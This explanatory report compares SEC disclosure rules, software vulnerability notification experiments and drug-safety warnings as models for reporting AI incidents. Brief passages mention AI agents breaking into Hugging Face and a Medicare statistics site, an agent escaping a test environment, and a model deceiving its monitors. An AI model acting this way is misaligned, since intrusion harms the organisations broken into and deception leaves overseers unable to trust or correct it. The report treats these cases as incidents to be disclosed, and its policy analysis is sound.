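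Some events, such as a bankruptcy, always require an 8-K. Others require one only if they are material, which means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider them important. If the outcome is uncertain, the company considers both its probability and its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing $500 million may therefore be material to a company even if a guaranteed loss of $5 million would not be.

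The four-day limit dates from 2004, when the SEC shortened deadlines of 5 to 15 days and expanded the list of reportable events. *Who Pays Attention to SEC Form 8-K?* (Ben-Rephael, Da and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that share prices adjusted to news earlier in the quarter after the change. The filings also became shorter and contained fewer figures, especially where the new deadline put companies under the most pressure.

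Companies send their filings to EDGAR, the SEC's database, which makes them public almost immediately. Anyone can search it for free or subscribe to a feed of a company's new filings. Companies also attach machine-readable tags to their financial figures and some other disclosures, so software can compare thousands of companies.

A filing notifies the SEC, but is only published for everyone else. Investors have to look for it, but only in one place, whereas someone who follows AI safety has to check each developer's website.

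### When does a website post count as public?

Companies used to give important news to favoured analysts before anyone else. The SEC restricted this in 2000 with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). If a company gives material non-public information to securities professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must also tell the public. It must do this at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, or promptly, usually within 24 hours, if it was unintentional. The company can file a Form 8-K with the SEC or use another method that reaches the public broadly.

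The regulation is aimed at people who trade or advise on trades, so a listed AI developer could still warn a regulator or a hacked company in private.

In 2008 the SEC issued guidance on when information on a company's website counts as public. Under the guidance, this depends on whether investors recognise the site as a place where the company releases news, whether the post makes the information available to the market in general, and whether investors have had reasonable time to react. A company that has never directed investors to its website can't assume that posting information there makes it public.

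The SEC applied the same reasoning to social media in 2013. The year before, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, had announced on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The page had over 200,000 followers, but Netflix had not told investors to expect company news there and did not file an 8-K. The SEC took no enforcement action, but said that companies could use social media for such announcements if they first told investors which accounts to watch, because investors would otherwise have no reason to look there, even if an account had a large audience.

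### Item 1.05 and its starting point

In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents and describe their nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Jenner & Block's *SEC Proposes Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* explains that the original proposal gave companies four business days to file, starting when they determined that an incident was material. The final rule kept that starting point. It requires companies to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, but sets no number of days for that decision. The US attorney general can postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

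Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday, 2 March 2026. Its staff spend three weeks working out what the intruder took, and on Monday, 23 March the company decides that the incident is material. The 8-K is due four days after that decision, on Friday, 27 March, which is 25 days after the discovery. If the four days ran from discovery, the filing would be due on 6 March. If the company decides that the incident is not material, it need not file under Item 1.05, and investors may never learn of the intrusion.

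Starting the clock late is reasonable because a company often can't tell on the first day whether an incident is serious, and a hasty filing could move the share price unnecessarily. But the company controls both the investigation and the decision that starts the clock. Ben-Rephael and colleagues point to studies suggesting that companies strategically delay 8-Ks, or file them under the wrong heading, to influence how much attention the filings get. New York's AI law leaves developers less room to delay, because its 72 hours can start with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

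Item 1.05 would also miss many of the AI incidents of 2026, because it covers only threats to the filing company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agent broke into another company's systems, the developer would have to consider filing only if its own systems or data had also been at risk. The other company might have to file if it was listed and judged the intrusion to be material.

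Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked. They say companies now report cyber incidents sooner and in a more comparable form, and they credit both the rule and SEC enforcement. Five banking and securities trade associations disagree. According to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026), they asked the SEC in April 2026 to repeal or considerably narrow Item 1.05 and the related annual disclosures. In the letter itself, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they ask for the same relief for foreign companies listed in the United States. The four-day rule was still in force in mid-September, when Merken and Scarcella described it.

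On 5 May, the SEC also proposed letting companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S in place of quarterly reports, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) says the comment period ran until 6 July. The plan was still a proposal when CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026) discussed it around September. If the SEC adopts the plan, investors in some companies will depend more on 8-Ks for news between reports. Before the proposal, Strauss and colleagues had argued that quarterly reports should be dropped only if event-driven reporting is strengthened.

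### How many investors read the filings?

Very few people download an annual report from EDGAR when it comes out. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined the database's server logs from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's 10-K only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company had nine requests on the filing day, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

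These figures leave out people who read the filing through Bloomberg or another data service, and one analyst's download may inform thousands of clients. The logs are also old. Still, nine requests is very few for a document that a company must prepare every year and anyone can read for free.

Raw download counts would have greatly overstated readership, because software makes so many of the requests. Notre Dame's Software Repository for Accounting and Finance offers a cleaned version of the logs with about 220 million records, down from more than 15 billion. Part of the reduction comes from combining each day's downloads of a filing into one record, and the rest from removing robot requests and irrelevant entries. An AI developer that counted every request for a system card could overstate its readership in the same way.

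Professional investors often know the news in an 8-K before the company files it. Ben-Rephael and colleagues measured professionals' attention by their searches and reading on Bloomberg terminals, and ordinary investors' attention by Google searches for a company's ticker symbol. Professionals' attention peaked on the day of the event, and ordinary investors' on the day of the filing. Ordinary investors' attention spiked only if the traditional news media covered the company unusually heavily.

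Range Resources, an energy company, for example, changed its management on 8 December 2011, and professionals were already searching for the company that day. On 13 December, the company filed its 8-K and issued a press release, which appeared on Bloomberg terminals within seconds, and the share price fell 4.57 percent. Google searches spiked the next day, when the price fell another 3.47 percent. That second drop reversed within days, so people who sold on 14 December had reacted to stale news and sold too cheaply. The researchers found a similar pattern across companies, with institutions profiting by trading against the latecomers. They conclude that the 8-K itself may do little to inform ordinary investors directly, though they do not recommend abolishing it.

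### When publicity matters more than publication

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, is a well-known case of investors reacting to information that was already public. On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran an article about the company's experimental cancer drugs. The shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, and they continued to close above $30 for the next three weeks. Yet Huberman and Regev (2001) pointed out in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* that the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times, had reported the findings more than five months earlier.

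Investors had shown some interest in the first report. The shares rose 28 percent, to $15.25, when the Nature paper came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. The company's finance chief attributed the much larger jump in May to awareness of the research, since there were no new findings. This single case, which the researchers chose because it was so striking, can't show how often such delays happen. Wide attention also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since some buyers paid $85 for shares that fell to $52 the same day.

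*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared the wording of US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of their earlier reports. Companies that made large changes tended to do worse afterwards, with lower profits and more bankruptcies. About 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone.

On average, share prices did not move when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had not noticed the changes. Prices adjusted over the following months, as the bad news emerged in other ways. An investor who bought shares in companies that had changed little, and bet against those that had changed a lot, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. For changes in the section on risk factors, the figure was as high as 1.88 points a month, or over 22 percent a year.

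Readers of the medical company Baxter's report of 23 February 2010 could have caught signs of trouble with its Colleague infusion pump. The company changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for the pump to one about "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the pump far more often than the year before and used the word "recall" 50 percent more. The share price did not react. Two months later the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening their rules for infusion pumps, and on 4 May it reported a recall of Baxter's pumps. The shares lost more than 20 percent in the two weeks around those articles.

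The researchers' explanation is that nearly every table in a financial report puts this year's figures beside those of earlier years, but the text has no such comparison. Over the period, the average 10-K grew to about six times its former length, and the number of changes from year to year rose more than twelvefold. Investors missed the differences even though they had money at stake and access to both versions. Readers of AI safety frameworks, who usually have less to gain, are unlikely to do better at spotting unannounced edits. The data end in 2014, and language models have since made it easy to compare documents, so investors may miss less now.

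### What happened when companies stopped mailing documents

Companies generally don't send information to each investor, and the main exception is the shareholder vote. Before an annual meeting, shareholders receive a proxy statement, which explains what they will be voting on and how to vote without attending. Companies once had to mail it. Under the SEC's "notice and access" rule, they can now either mail a short notice that the documents are on a website, or keep mailing the full set and also post it online. *Electronic Proxy Statement Dissemination and Shareholder Monitoring* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes the two systems. The change is a useful test because both groups of shareholders get something in the mail, and they differ only in how much work they must do to read the documents.

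Among retail shareholders, 5 percent of those who received only a mailed notice voted, compared with 30.9 percent of those who received a full printed set of proxy materials. These figures come from Broadridge, which distributes proxy materials, and are cited by DFIN (2019), which sells proxy services to companies.

That comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of mailing, because companies don't choose at random who gets what. A company may send full sets to its largest or most active shareholders, who would have voted more anyway. In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, Brav, Cain and Zytnick avoided this problem by studying companies that switched methods. Each switch affected only one group of accounts, so they could compare the change in that group's voting with the change among unaffected accounts and at companies that had not switched. They found that sending full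 sets raised turnout by 3 percentage points.

That is much less than the 26-point gap in Broadridge's figures, but it is still an increase of about 60 percent, because so few small shareholders vote. Part of the increase may come from convenience rather than more reading, since the full package includes a form to fill in and return.

The SEC saw the drop in voting and amended the rule, partly out of concern that the notice confused people, according to JD Supra's *SEC Revises the E-Proxy Rules*. Companies also seem to know that delivery matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Proxy Delivery Methods Show How Managers Rely on the Retail Shareholder Vote* (2017) reports that managers choose full mailing when the ballot includes executive pay or a proposal to weaken shareholders' rights. They may need small shareholders' votes on these questions. A sender that can choose between posting information online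 and mailing it may choose whichever suits its own interests.

In September 2026 the SEC (2026), citing advances in technology, proposed to end the separate requirement that companies deliver an annual report to their shareholders. Shareholders could still find the 10-K on EDGAR, but evidence from proxy voting suggests that some who would have looked at a delivered copy would not look for it there.

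### Do AI incidents appear in company filings?

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Many of these disclosures were generic or gave little information about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

Companies' securities filings almost never mention specific AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

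| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved, and in the rest it covered only one. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous advice might have warned investors about generative AI without mentioning that kind of harm.

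Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. The seven included none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

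Chincholikar and Chawla's study establishes that someone who relied on SEC filings could not have pieced together even the incidents already in the news. This does not mean that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably immaterial to investors, no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, and the study did not assess whether any particular company should have disclosed one. It also left out press releases, earnings calls and company websites, where investors may have learned of some incidents.

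The count looks reliable. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and when they read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, they found nothing that their searches had missed. The distinction between a legal consequence and general language is less reliable, since a second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the second row. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the sample, but even without the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5 percent of the remaining incidents had no specific disclosure. The researchers excluded incidents at private companies, so the results provide little evidence about developers such as OpenAI that were private throughout the period.

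### Should Form 8-K have an item for AI incidents?

The SEC has not adopted any disclosure rules specific to AI, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026). Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI item to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would not have to report a change to a model unless it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. It might have to report that a model had mispriced loans, that an AI failure had interrupted its service, or that it had suddenly lost access to another firm's model that its product depended on.

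They would pair this with a section in the annual 10-K on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it relies on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare companies. To cover large private developers, they would also reverse parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for companies to raise large sums from investors without taking on public reporting duties.

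Strauss and colleagues base their case for a separate item on 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all were about commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. A language model classified about two-thirds of the filings with usable text as positive. The largest technology companies filed few AI-related 8-Ks, with 14 from Amazon, 11 from Nvidia and 9 from Google. Companies often used a voluntary catch-all item, which suggests to Strauss and colleagues that they are unsure where AI news belongs. A dedicated item would give companies an obvious place to report bad news, but only if they first decided that the news was material.

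That condition is the main weakness of the proposal as a safety measure. Materiality depends on what matters to a reasonable investor in the company, and most of the people at risk from an AI system are not investors in the company behind it. A $50 million loss could be material to a company with annual sales of $200 million and trivial to one with sales of $400 billion, even if the same failure caused both losses. The biggest developers, whose models reach the most people, would therefore have the most freedom not to disclose. Chincholikar and Chawla found seven incidents in filings, and none was among Alphabet's 86 or Microsoft's 35, though many of those two companies' incidents were minor.

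Near misses are the least likely incidents to be disclosed. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and harms nobody may cost the company nothing, so a disclosure item for AI with a materiality test would leave this gap in federal law open.

Strauss and colleagues reply that courts, boards and investors already understand materiality, whereas technical thresholds for AI are arbitrary. They also want the SEC to set a lower threshold for materiality than companies now use, and to treat significant changes to safety guardrails as possible material events. Companies would then have to disclose more of what matters for safety, but still only when it also mattered to shareholders.

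Securities law can also help without a new item. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that the reports companies file under state AI laws may be compared with what they tell investors. A developer that reports a serious risk to a state agency but plays it down in a presentation to shareholders could face a lawsuit. This gives investors' lawyers a reason to read closely any AI safety documents they can obtain.

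*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reporting of AI incidents to an independent outside body, such as a government agency. Officials there could judge an incident by the harm it might have done to anyone, including people who own no shares in the company.

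## Does telling people about a software vulnerability get it fixed?

Notifying the owners of vulnerable computers helps, but most of them still do nothing. In field experiments between 2014 and 2018, emails raised the share of owners who fixed the problem by between almost zero and about 13 percentage points. Many of the emails reached nobody. An internet provider got better results by restricting infected customers' connections, so they could not miss the warning.

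### From private report to public alert

Researchers who discover a software vulnerability usually follow a sequence known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software.
2. If several vendors use the same code, a coordinator may bring them together.
3. Everyone involved keeps quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the vendor writes and tests a fix.
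4. The vendor releases the fix with a public advisory. The advisory carries a CVE identifier, a unique number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
5. Vendors, security agencies and scanning software alert users, who install the fix.

The private notice comes first because publication informs attackers too. Until a fix exists, users can often do little except switch the software off, while attackers can start working on an attack immediately. An embargo needs an end date, or a vendor could ignore the report indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-standing American coordinator, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor has a fix.

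Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, shows how much a fix can depend on who hears about the flaw early. It was in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, and it let anyone read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google found the flaw on 21 March and patched its own servers that day, but did not tell the OpenSSL team until 1 April. A security firm, Codenomicon, found it independently on 2 April. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release a fix, which came out on 7 April.

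Some large internet companies, including CloudFlare and Facebook, knew about the flaw in advance. Red Hat and Debian, which supply operating systems for servers, had less than a day's notice. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none, so their customers had to wait for updates. Potential attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of the disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues blame the hasty, poorly coordinated release for some of the delay in patching. However, they found no sign in traffic records from four sites that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public, which is some evidence that the secrecy worked.

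### Whom to tell

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosing a new flaw from notifying the people affected by a known one. Someone who finds a new flaw usually has one obvious party to tell, the vendor, whose engineers can write a fix. A known flaw may affect hundreds of thousands of machines, and the sender has to find a working contact address for each owner.

Someone who finds a vulnerability can reach the vendor in several ways. Under an internet standard from 2022, an organisation can put a file called security.txt at a fixed place on its website. The file gives a contact for security reports and an expiry date for the details, and it can link to the organisation's disclosure policy. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. If a vendor has no contact or doesn't answer, the finder can ask CERT/CC to help reach it. Sridhar,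 Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, studied the records of 434,000 emails that had passed through the centre since 1993.

Emails to guessed addresses often bounce. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the researchers wrote to the owners of vulnerable websites, 85 percent of their first emails to "security@" addresses bounced, compared with 62 percent for "info@". A security.txt file would prevent this problem, but it cannot guarantee that anyone is watching the inbox, as the delay to OpenAI's Medicare email showed.

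### Legal deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. A November 2021 directive requires federal civilian agencies to deal with each flaw by the due date in its catalogue entry. By default, agencies had six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021 and two weeks for all others, though CISA could set other dates.

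The catalogue is passive publication for private companies, which may read it and act on it, but each entry requires federal agencies to fix the vulnerability by a deadline and report their progress. It also helps that few vulnerabilities trigger such an order. Vendors and researchers publish tens of thousands of CVE identifiers a year, and an agency that treated them all as emergencies would soon stop responding urgently to any.

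The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The notices go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines and a final report due a month after the 72-hour notice.

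Suppose a manufacturer learns of an attack at 9 a.m. on 1 December and has a fix ready on 10 December. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 December, the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on 4 December and the final report by 24 December. Because the first deadline is counted from when the manufacturer learns of the attack, taking longer to investigate doesn't postpone it, whereas it can under the SEC's cyber rule.

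The Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what has happened and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the response team may tell them itself. The American state AI laws and the EU AI Act give affected outsiders no comparable right to be told.

These reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. It is too early to judge how well they work. The notices are confidential, so outsiders can't count them or check whether they arrived on time, and ENISA's first report on trends in them is not due until September 2028. The Act's article on fines takes effect only on 11 December 2027, so the notices filed before then will show how readily manufacturers report without the threat of an EU fine.

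### What happened when researchers sent notices

Publicity alone left many people uninformed about Heartbleed. *Survey* (2014), a news report on a Pew Research Center poll of 1,501 American adults, says that 39 percent had changed passwords or closed accounts by the end of April, but 36 percent of internet users had not heard of the flaw. Server operators did better at first, and all but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched within a day. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3 percent of popular sites that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

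Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the contacts responsible for about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and randomly divided the contacts into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May, so the second group served as a control for nine days. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide. After eight days, 39.5 percent of the notified contacts had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8 percent of those not yet notified. The researchers describe this as a 47 percent increase, which amounts to about 13 more contacts in every 100.

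*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notifications about less famous problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls with gaps for IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, and servers that attackers were using to amplify floods of traffic. Two weeks after the researchers sent operators detailed emails, the share who had fixed something was three times that of the comparison group for the control systems and 2.4 times for the firewalls, but no more than 18 percent of those notified had acted. The notices had no significant effect for the traffic amplifiers, perhaps because operators had ignored earlier warnings about them.

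Also in 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five groups for *Hey, You Have a Problem*. They contacted four groups through different channels and did not contact the fifth. Most of the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, which their owners could fix by installing an update. Another 925 had site-specific flaws for which no update existed. The team's 2018 experiment covered more than 24,000 sites, some with WordPress flaws and others with code repositories accidentally left open to the public.

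| Experiment | Problem | Fixed without a notice | Fixed after a notice | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Heartbleed | 26.8% | 39.5% | 8 days |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | WordPress flaws | 23.3% | 25.1–26.5% | About a month |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Site-specific flaws | 2.2% | 8.6–16.8% | About a month |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed code repositories | 13.0% | 20.4–25.8% | 6 weeks |
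| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | WordPress flaws | 14.2% | 15.8–17.7% | 6 weeks |

The ranges cover different channels or styles of message. The Heartbleed figures count contacts who fixed at least one machine, while the others count websites, so comparisons across rows are rough.

Notices made the least difference for WordPress, where many owners would have updated anyway. They made much more difference for site-specific flaws, which owners had no other way of learning about. The measured effect for site-specific flaws is slightly too large, because nine of the notified sites shared code that its supplier fixed for all of them on the same day, and by chance none of the unnotified sites used that code. Excluding those nine, about 11 percent of notified sites fixed the flaw, still around five times the rate among unnotified sites.

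Even for Heartbleed, which the whole industry had heard of, notification emails were useful because they listed the vulnerable machines. The 17 operators who answered Durumeric and colleagues' survey all said they had already known about the flaw and begun fixing it. Most often, they had missed the listed machines or did not control them directly.

### Where the notices got lost

*Make notifications great again* reports that a notice can fail because the sender can't identify the right person, or because the recipient distrusts, overlooks, ignores or misunderstands it. The 2018 experiment measured some of these failures. For about 13 percent of the sites with exposed repositories, none of the addresses the researchers tried worked. In one group of 1,548 such sites, the emails contained an image that loaded from the researchers' server when someone opened the message. The image loaded for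 490 sites, or 32 percent, but the share that opened the email may be higher because some email programs block images. At 129 of those sites, someone then opened the detailed report, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem.

Spam filters probably stopped many of the rest. The image loaded for about 10 percent of the sites whose email went through Google, compared with 37 percent of those that used smaller providers.

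People who open a report are likely to be more conscientious than those who don't, so the fix rate would not reach 74 percent if everyone opened it. Only about a third of the WordPress owners who opened both the email and the report fixed the flaw. A few of the others later said they thought the risk was small or feared that an update would break other parts of the site.

In 2016, researchers could confirm delivery of even fewer reports, only 2,064 of 35,832 (5.8 percent), according to *Hey, You Have a Problem*. That figure probably understates how many got through, because people can act without replying. More than 77 percent of the first group notified about Heartbleed never replied, yet 59 percent of those who didn't reply had begun patching within three weeks. A missing reply is therefore poor evidence of whether a notice arrived.

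### What made notices work better

Notifying a machine's operator directly was one of the clearest improvements. Two days after Li and colleagues sent their notices about firewalls, 9.8 percent of operators who received a detailed email had fixed something. The figure was 3.1 percent when the researchers wrote to national response teams and 1.4 percent when they asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the information on. The researchers suspect that US-CERT forwarded nothing. In 2016, the five hosting companies responsible for the most WordPress sites opened none of the reports on their 2,082 sites.

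Intermediaries can also be very effective. For site-specific flaws, the best results in 2016 came from trusted third parties, mostly because Ops-Trust, a closed community of security professionals, took up the reports. A sender who can't tell in advance whether an intermediary will be diligent should also write to the owner.

Other channels can reach people who ignore email. In 2018 Stock and colleagues took a sample of sites that had shown no reaction and tried again by hand. They emailed 91 sites at individually researched addresses, and nobody opened the report. Letters and phone calls got someone to open it at 18 of 113 sites. The work took about 60 hours for 364 sites, which is too labor-intensive for a mass campaign, but a company reporting a break-in to one victim could easily put in the same effort per site.

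The evidence on trust is weaker. Recipients told the researchers that the emails looked like phishing, and one American had never heard of Saarland University, which sent them. Hosting companies were readier to act on information from Germany's national response team than on the researchers' own emails. But a cryptographic signature proving who sent the email did not help. Among sites with exposed repositories, 22.5 percent fixed the problem after a signed email and 25.8 percent after an unsigned one. Most recipients probably don't check signatures, though they may recognise the sender's name.

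Longer messages don't reliably work better. Li and colleagues' detailed emails were about 55 percent more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap then narrowed and was not statistically significant. In a 2016 study by Stock and colleagues, WordPress owners fixed fewer sites after an email containing full details than after one with only a link. Translating notices into German or Dutch also backfired, because some recipients found it suspicious that an American university was writing in their own language.

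Recipients need a complete list of what to repair and how. Fewer than 60 percent of the operators who responded to Li and colleagues' notices fixed all their machines. After Heartbleed, site owners also had to replace the certificates that prove a site's identity, because an attacker might have copied the keys behind them. Only 10 percent of sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 percent of those that did reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

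One early reminder may help. In 2018, the gap in fix rates between notified and other sites with exposed repositories grew from 7 to 11 percentage points in the two weeks after a first reminder, and a second reminder added nothing. But every notified group got the reminders, so the gap might have grown without them. Li and colleagues ran a better test by sending a repeat notice, a month later, to a random half of the operators who had not acted, and found that it made no difference.

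The largest improvement over email came from restricting recipients' internet connections, which they could not overlook. Starting in November 2017, researchers worked with a broadband provider whose customers had cameras, routers and other devices infected with Mirai, a program that lets attackers control such devices remotely. They randomly assigned 40 customers to get an email and 40 to have their connection restricted, so that trying to browse the web brought up a page with instructions. Another 43 heard nothing for two weeks.

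After 14 days, 92 percent of the restricted customers had clean devices, compared with 77 percent of those who got an email and 74 percent of those who heard nothing. The email had no detectable effect. The typical infection lasted 26 hours among restricted customers and 66 hours among those who heard nothing. The groups were small, so the difference between 92 and 77 percent amounts to about six customers. The restriction was fairly mild, since customers could lift it themselves by filling in a form, at least the first two times. Much of its success may have come from making sure people saw the message.

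Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested the same approach on vulnerable devices in *Tell Me You Fixed It*. They concluded that it works better than other methods but cannot be a general solution. Few senders have the power to cut off the people they are warning.

Google has more of that power than most. When it combined a warning in search results with a full-page browser warning and an email, 54.6 percent of hacked websites recovered, compared with 43.4 percent after the search warning alone. Where it could contact the site's manager directly, more than 75 percent recovered. But Google did not assign these warnings at random, and the managers it could reach were probably more attentive to begin with.

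### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI agent's break-in is much like an ordinary software vulnerability. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and the Medicare statistics site, each victim was identifiable, could be contacted, and had a specific hole to close. The experiments suggest that the developer should contact the victim directly, list which systems and credentials the agent touched, and phone if no one confirms receipt. Phoning or writing individually to 100 affected organisations would take less than 20 hours at the 2018 team's pace.

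The comparison is weaker when the problem is a model's own behaviour. If a model sometimes deceives the people monitoring it, there may be no patch. The developer can retrain the model, limit its permissions or watch it more closely, but it can't point to a line of code and show that the fault has gone. That weakens the case for an embargo, which is easiest to justify when a fix will end it and could otherwise last indefinitely. Customers also have nothing to install, though they can stop using the model or give it less access. These experiments would also be hard to repeat, because researchers can scan a server from outside to see whether its owner has patched it but have no such test for how a customer uses a model.

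Another difference is that the AI developer may have caused the harm. In software, the finder is often an outsider who gains money or credit from a report and can publish if the vendor stalls. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held the evidence, its own agent was the intruder, and no outsider could set it a deadline. Voluntary norms that work for software researchers give a company in OpenAI's position much less reason to disclose quickly.

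The Cyber Resilience Act would close only part of this gap. It requires only the software's maker to alert the authorities, and only when a malicious actor is exploiting the software. A runaway agent may not count as a malicious actor. If OpenAI had warned the software maker JFrog after this duty began, rather than in July, JFrog might have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours. However, the Act would probably not have required OpenAI to warn JFrog.

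## Do drug-safety warnings reach doctors and change what they do?

Letters about drug risks reach many more doctors than a regulator's website does, but plenty of doctors miss them or don't act on them. Prescribing of a drug often falls after a warning, but doctors are less reliable at following specific advice, such as which patients should not take the drug. A warning can also put people off medicines that were right for them.

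### How reports turn into warnings

Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approving them, a practice called pharmacovigilance. About 10 percent of drugs on the market turn out to have a serious new risk that calls for regulatory action, according to *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012).

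Doctors, patients and drug companies all submit reports. In the United States, a company has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious adverse event that the drug's label does not already mention. In the European Union, companies report serious suspected reactions to a shared database called EudraVigilance. A report requires only a suspicion that the drug caused harm, whereas most of the reporting triggers in California's AI law require actual harm.

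Drug regulators both publish warnings and notify health professionals, often about the same risk. They can have the company change the drug's label or, in the United States, add a prominent boxed warning. Health professionals may also get a direct letter, often called a "Dear Doctor" letter. In Europe the manufacturer sends it on the regulators' instructions. *Social Media Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Drug Safety Communication* describes how the FDA also issues public alerts to professionals and patients through online media and other channels.

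A single report of a suspected side effect seldom proves that the drug caused it, because patients are already ill and many take several medicines. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes how a doctor named McBride wrote to the Lancet about babies born with malformed limbs after their mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other readers had seen the same thing. Regulators now routinely collect such reports and look for side effects that are reported unusually often with a particular drug.

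Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 40 of them describe a disturbed heart rhythm. Of its million reports about all other drugs, 10,000 describe the same problem. The problem therefore appears in 4 percent of reports about the new drug and 1 percent of the rest, a ratio of 4. This is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug quadruples the risk, because the database has no record of people who took the drug without trouble, and news coverage may have prompted doctors to report. Experts therefore read the individual cases, look for other explanations and check other data before the regulator decides whether to warn doctors, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

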